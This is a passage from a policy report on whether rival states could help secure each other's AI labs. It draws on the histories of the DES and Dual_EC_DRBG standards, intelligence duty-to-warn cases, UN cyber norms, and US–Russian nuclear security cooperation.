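A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of ones and zeros called bits. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wanted a cipher that American companies and civilian agencies could share. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the bureau asked for proposals a second time in August 1974 and received one from IBM. The bureau published the design for comment in 1975, held two workshops on it in 1976, and issued it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Staff from the National Security Agency (NSA) took part in the work.

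IBM had used keys of up to 128 bits in an earlier cipher, Lucifer, but a DES key has only 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 56 bits allow 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, and 64 bits would have allowed 256 times as many. According to an internal NSA history that was later declassified, the agency tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), however, the committee's staff found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, but had not tampered with the design.

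### Why the S-boxes made DES stronger

DES scrambles 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the bits with part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, that each replace six bits with four. The other steps only shuffle bits or add them together, and an attacker could undo those with fairly simple algebra, so the security of DES depends heavily on the S-boxes. IBM published the tables without fully explaining how it had chosen them, and critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

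People at IBM disagreed about the NSA's role in designing DES. Alan Konheim recalled sending the S-boxes to Washington and getting different ones back, while Walter Tuchman, who led the DES team, said the agency had not dictated a single wire. The Senate staff wrote that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes.

The suspicion lasted until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published a method called differential cryptanalysis in 1990. An attacker gets the victim's system to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits, then compares the results. If an S-box turns one difference into another unusually often, the pattern reveals parts of the key. DES resisted the method surprisingly well. Coppersmith wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that an attacker would need more than 10^15 bytes, or a million gigabytes,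 of chosen text.

Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, explained that the team had built in safeguards against differential cryptanalysis from the start. Biham and Shamir added a note to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* saying that IBM's team had known of the method in 1974. Coppersmith wrote that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the S-boxes would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers.

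The final substitution tables (S-boxes) made DES stronger, whoever chose them, while the shorter key made it weaker. The most likely explanation is that the NSA wanted a cipher with no shortcuts, so that an attacker would have to try every key. Any good mathematician, including a Soviet one, could have exploited bad S-boxes, but only those who could afford an enormous machine could exploit a short key.

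### The falling price of a DES key

In 1977, the Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated the cost of a machine that could find a DES key by trying every possible key. As Clayton summarises it, their paper design was for a $20 million machine that could recover one key per day. Its million chips would each test a million keys a second, so it could try all 72 quadrillion keys in about 20 hours. NBS held a workshop on designing such a machine, and defenders of DES thought it would cost more than Diffie and Hellman had estimated.

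Chips kept getting cheaper. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours on average. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a key-search machine with two companies (*DES Key Search Project*). It cost less than $250,000 and found the key to a public test message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

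Ignoring inflation, only OC5 attackers, the most capable states on RAND's scale, could have afforded the 1977 machine. The 1998 machine would have been within the budget of OC3, the class that includes crime syndicates. If the NSA wanted a cipher that only a rich state could break, it had one for perhaps 15 years. A security standard for AI labs that only rich states can defeat could also come within reach of criminals as attacks get cheaper.

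### The secret number behind Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers, which computers use to make secret keys. Such a generator keeps a secret number called its state. At each step it calculates an output from the state and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output and the keys made from those outputs. The NSA wrote Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST published it in 2006 as one of four approved generators.

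The generator uses points on an elliptic curve. A point is a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) that satisfies an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, where all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. A rule for adding points combines two of them to get a third. If *P* is a point and *s* is a whole number, *sP* means *P* added to itself *s* times. A computer can calculate *sP* from *s* and *P* quickly, but if the curve is large and well chosen, nobody has published a practical way to find *s* from *P* and *sP*.

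Everyone who follows the standard uses the same two points, *P* and *Q*. When the state is *s*, the generator does two things:

1. It calculates *sQ* and outputs the *x* value of that point, minus the first 16 bits.
2. It calculates *sP* and takes the *x* value of that point as its next state.

Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person sees an output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. Each possible *x* gives at most two values of *y*, and either will do, so it is easy to reconstruct *sQ*. Multiplying this point by *d* gives

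*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

and the *x* value of *sP* is the generator's next state. Checking the prediction against the next output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right.

The same trick works with ordinary remainders in place of points. If all numbers are remainders after division by 101, with *Q* = 7 and *d* = 5, then *P* = 35. A state of 12 gives an output of 12 × 7 = 84 and a next state of 12 × 35 = 420, which leaves a remainder of 16. Someone who knows *d* can get the same 16 from the output alone, because 5 × 84 is also 420. Anyone could work out *d* from *P* and *Q* in this toy version, but on a large elliptic curve only someone who helped choose the points is likely to know it.

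Whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and calculated *P* from it. The published points look the same either way, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone knew *d*.

### From a warning to a withdrawal

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, explained the problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They had made their own pair of points with a known *d* and found that they could predict the rest of the output from about 32 bytes. They did not accuse the NSA of planting a back door, but they suggested choosing a fresh, random *Q* for each use of the generator or dropping many more bits from each output.

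NIST kept the generator. Users could make their own points under the standard, but products that needed government certification had to use the official ones. Dual_EC_DRBG was much slower than the alternatives, so engineers had little reason to choose it, but RSA Security made it the default in a widely used software toolkit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that RSA had received $10 million from the NSA under a contract that involved this choice. RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed generator in its products.

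Documents from Edward Snowden described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, that aimed partly to influence encryption standards. The New York Times reported in September 2013 that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson found in Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised against using the generator the same month, dropped it from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and published the final version without it in 2015.

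Nobody outside the NSA has seen the agency use *d*, so the case is circumstantial. But it is strong, and it explains why anyone would have pushed such a slow generator when better ones were available.

### An intruder changes Juniper's locks

The American company Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its NetScreen firewalls, which many organisations relied on to encrypt traffic between their offices. Juniper added the generator in 2008, a year after the public warning, but with its own *Q* in place of the NSA's. Juniper said it also fed the output through a second generator, which should have hidden the numbers an attacker needed, but a programming error skipped that step. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, who reverse-engineered the software in 2016, found that the unprotected output could reveal the firewall's keys.

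In 2012 someone got into Juniper's systems and replaced the company's *Q* with another value. If the intruder chose that value so that they knew the matching *d*, they could decrypt traffic recorded from the affected firewalls. Juniper didn't disclose the tampering until December 2015. Nobody has publicly established who did it, but Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed APT5, a hacking group that many researchers link to China.

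A planted weakness like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG would seem safer to its author than the software flaws that agencies kept secret, described in the last section. Other people rediscover those flaws, but they can't work out *d* from the published points. Juniper's intruder didn't need *d*, however. The generator was already in the firewalls, so the intruder only had to change one number, and the products went on working as before.

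Even a planted weakness that nobody changes depends on keeping *d* secret. If the chance of someone stealing it were 3 percent a year, an invented figure, the chance over ten years would be about 26 percent. After WannaCry, 3 percent doesn't seem high for a secret held by an intelligence agency.

### What NIST changed

American law requires NIST to consult the NSA on security standards, and NIST had far fewer cryptographers than the NSA. In 2014, outside experts who reviewed NIST's work recommended that it hire more, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016, NIST published a formal process for writing cryptographic standards, with commitments to openness and public comment, and it now reviews old standards regularly. In May 2026, for example, its review board asked for public comments on its guidelines for Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that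 protects most web traffic. By November, NIST (2026) had published the comments and listed the changes it planned.

NIST had already run a more open process to replace DES. In an international contest that began in 1997, cryptographers attacked one another's designs in public. NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

NIST then used a similar contest to find post-quantum encryption methods, which should resist a future quantum computer. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), there were no carefully examined standards of this kind in 2015, and NIST released the first in 2024. Public attacks exposed weak candidates during the contest. In 2022, researchers broke Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop and SIKE in about an hour.

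The reforms make it harder for the NSA to write most of a standard with few outsiders watching, though the agency still takes part in the process.

### The quarrel over post-quantum encryption

One winner of that contest was ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. The dispute is about whether to use it alone. In a hybrid system, the computers also run an older elliptic-curve method and combine the two results, so a spy has to break both. *Post-quantum traditional (PQ/T) hybrid key agreement mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) defined three such combinations in August. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the TLS standard, was also considering a version with ML-KEM alone, which the NSA's rules for classified systems favour.

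Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design the elliptic-curve method in the most common hybrid, has opposed the ML-KEM-only version from the beginning. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) quotes him comparing the NSA's current efforts with its promotion of Dual_EC_DRBG.

The comparison is only partly fair. Williams (2025) points out in *NSA up to their old tricks* that Bernstein doesn't claim ML-KEM has a backdoor, only that it might be weak. ML-KEM also went through years of public attack, unlike Dual_EC_DRBG. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Dukhovni (2026) defends the draft as a stable description for people who have already decided to use ML-KEM alone, since the IETF would publish it for information without recommending it. Bernstein's side can reply that a second layer adds little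 overhead and that spies are recording traffic now. Anyone who later breaks ML-KEM could read every recorded session that relied on it alone.

The IETF has no membership and decides by "rough consensus", which its working-group chairs judge. The chairs found no consensus after a first call for objections in late 2025, but declared consensus on 19 July 2026 after a third call. They put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, the chairs declined to release any further analysis.

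Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, thinks the decision was defensible but criticises the chairs for publishing a fraction without explaining it. That seems right, because in a dispute about whether a spy agency has too much influence, the losing side needs to be able to check the count.

### The NSA's warning of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affected some of the encryption now in use. Officials did not name any broken method and said the discoveries posed no immediate, widespread threat.

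Outsiders had to guess the rest from the NSA's list of methods to look for, which did not include 256-bit elliptic curves among the approved ones. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported hearing from a reliable source that someone had broken one of these curves, P-256. Cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can yet use the attack. The next day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing separate research Anthropic had published.

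In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew of the weakness and kept it secret to use for spying. Nobody outside the agency can answer that. He adds that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. But the NSA's list also leaves out Curve25519, which Bernstein designed without the agency. If the guesses about 256-bit curves are right, the weakness comes from their size or their mathematics, and the NSA didn't plant it in P-256.

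In its hurry, the NSA also accepted the most common hybrid, which it had previously advised against. This is some evidence against the theory that the NSA wanted ML-KEM used alone because it could break ML-KEM. The evidence isn't strong, because the hybrid's older half uses Curve25519, and if AI has weakened that curve, most of the hybrid's protection comes from ML-KEM anyway.

### Writing a standard that rivals could both use

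China would have good reason to suspect a lab security standard that the NSA helped write, and the United States would suspect one from China's Ministry of State Security. China already has its own commercial ciphers, and in 2025 it invited proposals for its own post-quantum methods. National pride and industrial policy may explain part of that, but distrust caused by Dual_EC_DRBG probably contributed too.

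The two countries could remove one source of suspicion by choosing any fixed numbers together. Each country would pick a random number and publish a short code that commits the country to that number without revealing it. Both would then reveal their numbers, and a public formula would combine them into *Q*. Neither country could steer the result, so neither would know *d*.

The labs could also use the hybrid approach to encrypt stored weights twice, once with an American cipher and once with a Chinese one, using separate keys. If the NSA knew a secret way through the first and China's spies knew one through the second, neither could read the file alone. Criminals who found only one of the two weaknesses couldn't read it either. Double encryption would slow access and give the labs more software to maintain, and an intruder could still copy the weights while a model was running, when the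 computer has to decrypt them.

Public testing would make a hidden weakness harder to plant, but only if someone acts on the results. Shumow and Ferguson warned about Dual_EC_DRBG six years before NIST told people to stop using it. Even a lab that follows a sound standard could also buy a product with a backdoor.

Openness also has a drawback for the helper. IBM and the NSA could have ended the suspicion about the S-boxes in 1975 by explaining them, but they would have given away a method for attacking other countries' ciphers. That loss is part of *R* in the earlier inequality, the harm from what the help reveals. An American expert who insists that a Chinese lab shield one particular cable may reveal that the NSA can read it. If the expert gives no reason, the Chinese engineers may suspect a trick and leave the cable unshielded.

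A contest as long as NIST's eight-year post-quantum one would miss the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029. For encryption, at least, the two countries wouldn't have to start from scratch. Cryptographers around the world have been publicly trying to break AES since the 1990s, and Chinese engineers can read all their findings without asking the NSA.

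## Rivals that cooperate against third parties while spying on each other

An intelligence agency that learns of a terrorist plot in a rival country can warn the rival's government without helping to secure any of its computers. American agencies have warned both Iran and Russia of plots while spying on both. At the United Nations, rival states have also agreed on rules against damaging one another's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, but they still hack one another for information. Rivals can evidently cooperate while spying on each other, but helping to secure a rival's AI labs requires more of a government than sharing warnings or agreeing to such rules.

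### The American duty to warn

American agencies put more emphasis on sharing threat warnings after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998, according to VOA's *US Invoked 'Duty to Warn' Ahead of Moscow Attacks* (2024). In July 2015 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, formalized the practice in Intelligence Community Directive 191. When an agency gets "credible and specific information" that someone is about to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person or group, it must warn the intended victims or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The directive covers foreigners as well as Americans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015).

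Techdirt's *James Clapper Says Intelligence Community Has 'Duty To Warn' Endangered People* (2015) reprints the directive's six exceptions. Agencies don't have to warn people who already know about the threat, who are in danger only because they joined an armed conflict, or who are themselves terrorists, drug traffickers or violent criminals. They can also stay silent if they have no reasonable way to deliver the warning. The other two exceptions let agencies withhold a warning that would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information.

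If the danger is smaller, the agency can deliver the warning anonymously. Congress has since built on the directive, but *Title 50, §3374* of the U.S. Code deals with threats to Americans inside the United States. Warning a rival is still largely the agencies' choice, and outsiders rarely learn of the warnings that agencies decided not to give.

A court case shows why agencies worry about exposing their sources. Press freedom groups asked four agencies for any records about a duty to warn Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018. The agencies refused to confirm or deny that they had any. In *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA*, federal appeals judge Katsas (2021) accepted their reasons. Confirming that records existed would show that the United States had been able to learn about the plot, and a plotter who had discussed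 it over only one channel would then know the Americans were watching that channel. Denying that records existed would reveal a blind spot.

### Kerman and Crocus City Hall

On 3 January 2024 two suicide bombers killed 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman. The victims had gathered to mark four years since an American drone killed General Qasem Soleimani. The United States had privately warned Iran that ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, was preparing an attack, according to an official cited in Associated Press' *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* (2024). The two countries have no diplomatic relations, and the official did not explain how the United States delivered the warning. Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) reported that the warning arrived more than a week before the bombing.

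Despite that headline, Iran may have acted on the warning. Security around Soleimani's tomb was so tight that the bombers set off their explosives outside the cemetery, according to the Iran Times (2024). Tehran never publicly acknowledged the warning, and the state news agency carried a denial from unnamed sources. The sources added that even if the story were true, Washington would only have been trying to protect itself from Iran's response.

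Two months later the CIA's Moscow station told Russian officials that ISIS-K was planning an attack in the city, according to The New York Times' *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). The US embassy warned the public the next day, 7 March, to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours. The Washington Post reported that the private warning named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow, as a possible target. On 22 March gunmen stormed the hall and killed more than 140 people.

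Russian agencies seem to have taken the warning seriously at first. One American official told the Post that the warning also mentioned a plan to attack a synagogue, and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced on 7 March that it had stopped such an attack. A 15-year-old who worked in the hall's coat check described stricter searches and trained dogs. But the timing in the warning was wrong, and some American officials thought the Russians relaxed after nothing happened within a few days. On 19 March Putin called the warnings "outright blackmail".

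Sergei Naryshkin, who heads Russia's foreign intelligence service, later complained that the information was too general to identify the attackers. That could be true even if the warning named the right building. The Americans also withheld some details because they feared Russia might discover their sources, according to a New York Times report quoted by Antiwar.com. After the attack, Russian leaders blamed Ukraine and the United States. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) criticizes the Kremlin for treating the warning itself as "proof" of American involvement.

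### Earlier tips between Washington and Moscow

In December 2017 the CIA told Russia about a planned bombing of the Kazan Cathedral in St Petersburg. The Kremlin said the tip was enough to find and detain the suspects. Putin phoned Trump to thank him and promised that Russia would warn the United States of any threats, according to MPR News' *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings* (2017). Another American tip helped Russia stop an attack in the same city in 2019.

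The first tip came a year after Washington expelled dozens of Russian diplomats, many of them suspected spies. American officials had also concluded that Russian intelligence interfered in the 2016 election. So the two countries continued to cooperate against terrorists after one had caught the other spying. After the Crocus City Hall attack, White House spokesman John Kirby ruled out broader cooperation, saying there would be no "security assistance" between the two countries.

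Tips have also gone in the other direction. In 2011 the FSB warned the FBI and CIA about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a Chechen-born man living in the United States. The FBI looked into him for three months and found no link to terrorism. In 2013 Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. According to RFE/RL's *What A Missed Terror Warning Says About U.S.-Russian Ties And Putin's Thinking*, an official US review found flaws in how the American agencies had handled the tip, but also found that the FSB had not answered a request for more information.

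### Why a warning is cheap to give and hard to believe

A warning about ISIS-K probably comes from spying on ISIS-K. Russian officials might work out how American agencies spy on that group, but they would learn little about how those agencies spy on Russia. Extra security at a concert hall doesn't get in the way of American spies either, so *s* in the earlier inequality is close to zero. The main drawback is *R*, what the help reveals, and the agency can limit that by leaving out details.

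Hall (2017), who ran Russian operations at the CIA, argues in *Intelligence Sharing With Russia* that an imminent terrorist attack overrides the usual precautions. In his account, American agencies can normally take time to weigh the risks of sharing intelligence, but when terrorists are about to attack, people could die if the agencies delay. No Western government would want to explain that it had let people die to protect a source.

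But the details that an agency removes are often the ones that would convince a suspicious government. The recipient must decide whether to trust a rival's claim without seeing the evidence, and usually asks what the rival stands to gain. The embassy's public alert came a week before Russia's presidential election. Mark Galeotti, a British expert on Russian security agencies, told RFE/RL that Putin probably took it for an attempt to frighten voters away from the polls. Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela was similarly "suspicious and incredulous" in 2004, when American officials warned it of a plot to kill him.

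Hall is pessimistic about any closer relationship. He thinks Russian services share information mainly to gain an advantage, and might use an electronic channel for terrorism tips to break into American networks. The FBI's joint investigations with Russian agencies into cybercrime and organised crime often went well until the Russians ended them when they seemed to be getting close to someone with government connections. In 2016 Russia charged officers in the FSB's cyber unit with treason, and leaks to the Russian press suggested they were charged for working with Americans.

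CEPA goes further, arguing that the United States gains nothing from sharing information with Russia. That seems wrong about warnings, because Russian agencies have stopped attacks with American help, Americans in Moscow were also at risk in 2024, and sending a short message risks little even if the recipient ignores it. The argument is stronger against joint investigations, which expose far more of each side's people and methods.

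### What the UN norms forbid

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. According to the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), a state should not breach its international obligations by carrying out or knowingly supporting cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or stops it from serving the public. States should also protect their own critical infrastructure and respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack.

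Under the norm on software flaws, states should "encourage responsible reporting of ICT [information and communications technology] vulnerabilities" and share information about available remedies. The norm sets no deadline and is compatible with both the American review board and China's reporting rule.

None of the norms mentions espionage. The experts wrote that norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit" anything that international law otherwise allows, and no general treaty bans spying in peacetime. They probably also left espionage out because they needed consensus, and their countries included several of the world's most active cyber spies, which would not have agreed to stop.

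### Whether spying is legal

Almost every country punishes foreign spies at home and sends its own abroad. International lawyers disagree about what this means for the legality of spying. The most cited study, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), gives a group of legal experts' views on how international law applies to cyber operations. It concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not illegal in itself, but that a state can break the law by the way it spies. For example, an intrusion that damages a hospital's computers isn't lawful just because its purpose was to gather information.

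The experts disagreed about sovereignty, a state's right to control what happens on its territory. Most thought that copying data remotely was lawful, however valuable the data. A few thought that a sufficiently serious theft, such as stealing nuclear launch codes, would violate the victim's sovereignty. Most also thought that an agent who enters another country and plugs a device into a computer there violates that country's sovereignty. On the majority view, an intelligence service could lawfully copy a model's weights from abroad but could not lawfully send someone into the lab to do it.

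Governments disagree too. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that sovereignty does not create a separate rule against cyber intrusions. France took a much stricter view in 2019. In 2020 China proposed that states should oppose the theft of important data from one another's critical infrastructure, which goes well beyond the UN norm. Each government can object to some spying by others under its own legal views, but none has given up spying itself.

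Officials often treat a successful intrusion as fair play. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken government personnel records on about 21.5 million people. Clapper called China the leading suspect and said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." Less than a month later, he signed the duty-to-warn directive.

### The 2015 pledge between Obama and Xi

That September, Obama and Xi announced an agreement that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to set up a hotline. The theft of the personnel records would not have broken the intellectual property pledge, because those records are useful to spies rather than to companies.

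It is hard to tell how much the pledge changed. The security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to break into American technology and drug companies within days of the announcement. But in June 2016 another security company, FireEye, counted fewer than ten network break-ins a month by the Chinese groups it followed, down from about 60 in February 2013.

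Most of that fall came before the pledge. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge and shortly after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients. Some groups may simply have become harder to detect. The pledge probably helped keep the numbers down for a while.

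By late 2018 American officials considered the pledge broken. Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China had gone well outside its terms. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with acting in association with the Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusations. Kimmel's description of the pledge as short-lived seems fair, but the two governments had agreed, within months of a huge intelligence theft, to restrain some spying and to help each other against criminals.

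### The UN talks in 2026

The UN's permanent forum on these questions, the Global Mechanism, held its first full session in New York on 20–24 July 2026. It inherited the 11 norms and the old disagreement about them. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), while other states think the existing rules are sufficient and want governments to carry them out. The forum decides by consensus, so any state can block a new rule, including one against spying.

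EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) therefore expects practical work instead of new norms. One likely task is making the UN's directory of national contact points usable in crises. The previous forum had no mandate to discuss AI, but the new one can choose its subjects more freely. Its first chair also co-chairs the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Two smaller groups, one on specific cyber threats and one on helping countries build their skills, were due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December.

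States have also restricted who can take part. A single member state's objection was enough to block an outside organisation's accreditation, and 50 of the 92 that applied were blocked. An AI company that wanted to explain what an attack on a lab looks like might be refused accreditation too.

### Whether the rules would protect an AI lab

The UN norms let each state decide which infrastructure is critical. The US government's 2013 list of 16 critical sectors includes information technology but has no separate category for AI. Washington or Beijing could easily designate its frontier labs as critical, and would have a good argument for doing so once hospitals and banks depended on the labs' models. Its rival might not accept the designation, since the norms are voluntary and nobody rules on disputes.

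Calling frontier labs critical infrastructure would also protect them less than one might hope, because the norm forbids damage and disruption but not copying. The two sets of rules would probably apply this way if both governments accepted that label and considered the 2015 pledge still in force.

| What a state does to a rival's lab | UN norm on critical infrastructure | 2015 US–China pledge |
|---|---|---|
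| Copies the weights for its own spies or army | Doesn't forbid it | Doesn't forbid it |
| Copies the weights for its companies | Doesn't forbid it | Forbids it |
| Corrupts the training of an unreleased model | Unclear, since nobody depends on the model yet | Doesn't forbid it |
| Shuts down a model that hospitals are using | Forbids it, if it breaches international law | Doesn't forbid it |

The first two rows involve the same intrusion and the same stolen file. They differ only in the thief's intention, which may change. A Chinese intelligence service could steal an American model to study its hacking capabilities, then give it to a company a year later. An American agency that stole a training method from a Chinese lab might use it in a military system being built by an American company. In both countries, the companies that would profit from a stolen model also supply the state, so either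 government could plausibly describe almost any theft as national security work.

The pledge has other gaps. It covers only theft by computer, so it does not apply to an engineer who carries documents out of the building. It also covers only what a government does or knowingly supports, and Beijing's alleged awareness of the distillation campaigns would not be enough to break it.

### Telling a rival that criminals are in its lab

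Suppose American spies learn that a ransomware gang has broken into a Chinese lab and is close to stealing the model weights. The duty-to-warn directive probably wouldn't oblige them to tell Beijing, because a theft is not an impending killing, even if someone later uses the model to make a weapon. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) raises the possibility that the duty could extend to serious hacks. Techdirt doubts it, because the exception for protecting intelligence sources and methods would cover most such hacks. The Americans could still choose to warn Beijing, and Chinese spies could likewise choose to warn Washington if the target were an American lab.

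What the warning would reveal depends on how they found out. If they saw the lab's passwords for sale on a criminal forum, they could say so without admitting anything about their access to the lab. If they noticed the gang because they were in the same network, the warning might expose them. Chinese officials would have to guess which of these had happened.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much Chinese officials might infer from an American warning. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance that American spies are in the lab's network. Spies there would have a 50 percent chance of noticing the gang. Separately, American agencies have a 10 percent chance of hearing about the break-in from the criminal side. The agencies always pass on what they learn from either source. If a warning arrives, the officials should raise their estimate to about 70 percent. But if the chance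 of hearing from the criminal side were 40 percent, the estimate should rise only to about 43 percent. A country known to watch criminal gangs closely can therefore warn its rival with less risk of exposing its own spies.

The absence of a warning would also reveal information, as it did in the Khashoggi case. If the United States always warned China about criminals in Chinese labs, a theft without a warning would suggest that American spies had seen nothing. So an agency can't promise to warn every time if it wants to keep its rival unsure of what it can see.

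The lab's response is a bigger problem. Russia could guard a concert hall without looking for American spies, but a lab that hears about an intruder will search its logs, reset passwords and rebuild machines, and may well find the foreign agency as well as the gang. The agency could reduce this risk by naming a single stolen account, if that is how the gang got in. The lab could then close the account without searching the whole network, although a careful security team would probably search it anyway.

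One advantage of such a tip over a terrorism warning is that the recipient can check it. Russian officials couldn't confirm that gunmen were coming until they arrived, but a lab can test whether a password works or look up what an account has been doing. It could therefore act on a tip from a government it distrusted, or on an anonymous one. It would still have to consider whether the tip was a trick, perhaps meant to make it suspend a valuable engineer or to show the sender how its security team reacts.

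The two governments could send tips through the incident channel they agreed on in September, or through their computer emergency teams, which the UN norms say states should neither attack nor use for attacks. Chan notes that the governments have already shared some information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. But the FBI's experience with Russia suggests that if the trail from a Chinese lab led to a hacker who also worked for an American agency, or the reverse, the government that employed the hacker would probably stop answering questions.

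## What nuclear security cooperation shows about suspicion and access

From the early 1990s until 2014, the United States paid for fences, locks, alarms and training at sites where Russia kept nuclear weapons and the material for making them. This cooperation is the closest precedent for one rival helping to secure another's AI labs. Both governments wanted to keep bombs away from terrorists, but Russia often refused to let Americans into the buildings the United States was offering to protect.

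### Paying to guard Russian plutonium

The Soviet Union protected its nuclear sites mainly by closing off whole cities, watching the workers and punishing rule-breakers severely. That system weakened when the country broke up in 1991. Russia inherited about 600 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, enough for almost 40,000 bombs, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress. Nuclear workers were getting their wages late and organised crime was growing, so employees had a motive to steal and possible buyers.

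In late 1991 Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to reduce these dangers. The Defense Department's Nunn-Lugar programme, formally Cooperative Threat Reduction, helped former Soviet states destroy missiles and submarines and guard warheads. In 1995 the Energy Department set up a separate programme, Material Protection, Control, and Accounting, to secure bomb material. It paid for fences, vault doors, tamper-resistant seals, badge systems, and databases that recorded what each building held. At the Mayak plutonium plant, it placed interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium.

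The two departments committed $1.8 billion to securing Russian weapons sites between 1992 and 2002, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). By then the Energy Department had helped protect 38 percent of Russia's bomb material. On the Nunn-Lugar programme's 15th anniversary, the White House said 160 buildings holding bomb material and more than 75 percent of Russian warhead sites were secure, according to World Nuclear News' *Security of Russian nuclear facilities enhanced*.

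Much of the trust came from scientists. In February 1992 the directors of the American and Russian weapons design laboratories visited one another, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Nuclear cooperation essential*. The Americans went to the formerly secret cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos, had been asking the Energy Department for such a trip since 1990. In the Nuclear Museum's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, recorded in 2001, he recalled that department officials had been too cautious until the Soviet collapse made them worry about where Soviet weapons scientists would go. Viktor Mikhailov, who soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy, got approval directly from President Yeltsin.

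These "lab-to-lab" contacts began with unclassified science and led to joint work on guarding nuclear material. Lindemuth, who reviewed them, notes that the leaders of the Russian weapons laboratories strongly favoured joint science. The leaders were therefore getting something they wanted while they discussed weaknesses in their own security.

### Which buildings stayed closed

American project teams wanted to enter each building to confirm what material it held, design a suitable system, check that the Russians had installed the equipment properly, and see that staff used it as intended. The Russian atomic energy ministry objected on national security grounds and cited laws on state secrets.

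In 2001, according to GAO, Russia was keeping the Americans out of 104 of the 252 buildings that needed better security. The Americans could enter every building that stored fuel for the Russian navy and 88 percent of the buildings at civilian sites, but only 27 percent of those at weapons laboratories. Access was lowest in the weapons complex, which held most of the bomb material and was where the Americans most wanted to help.

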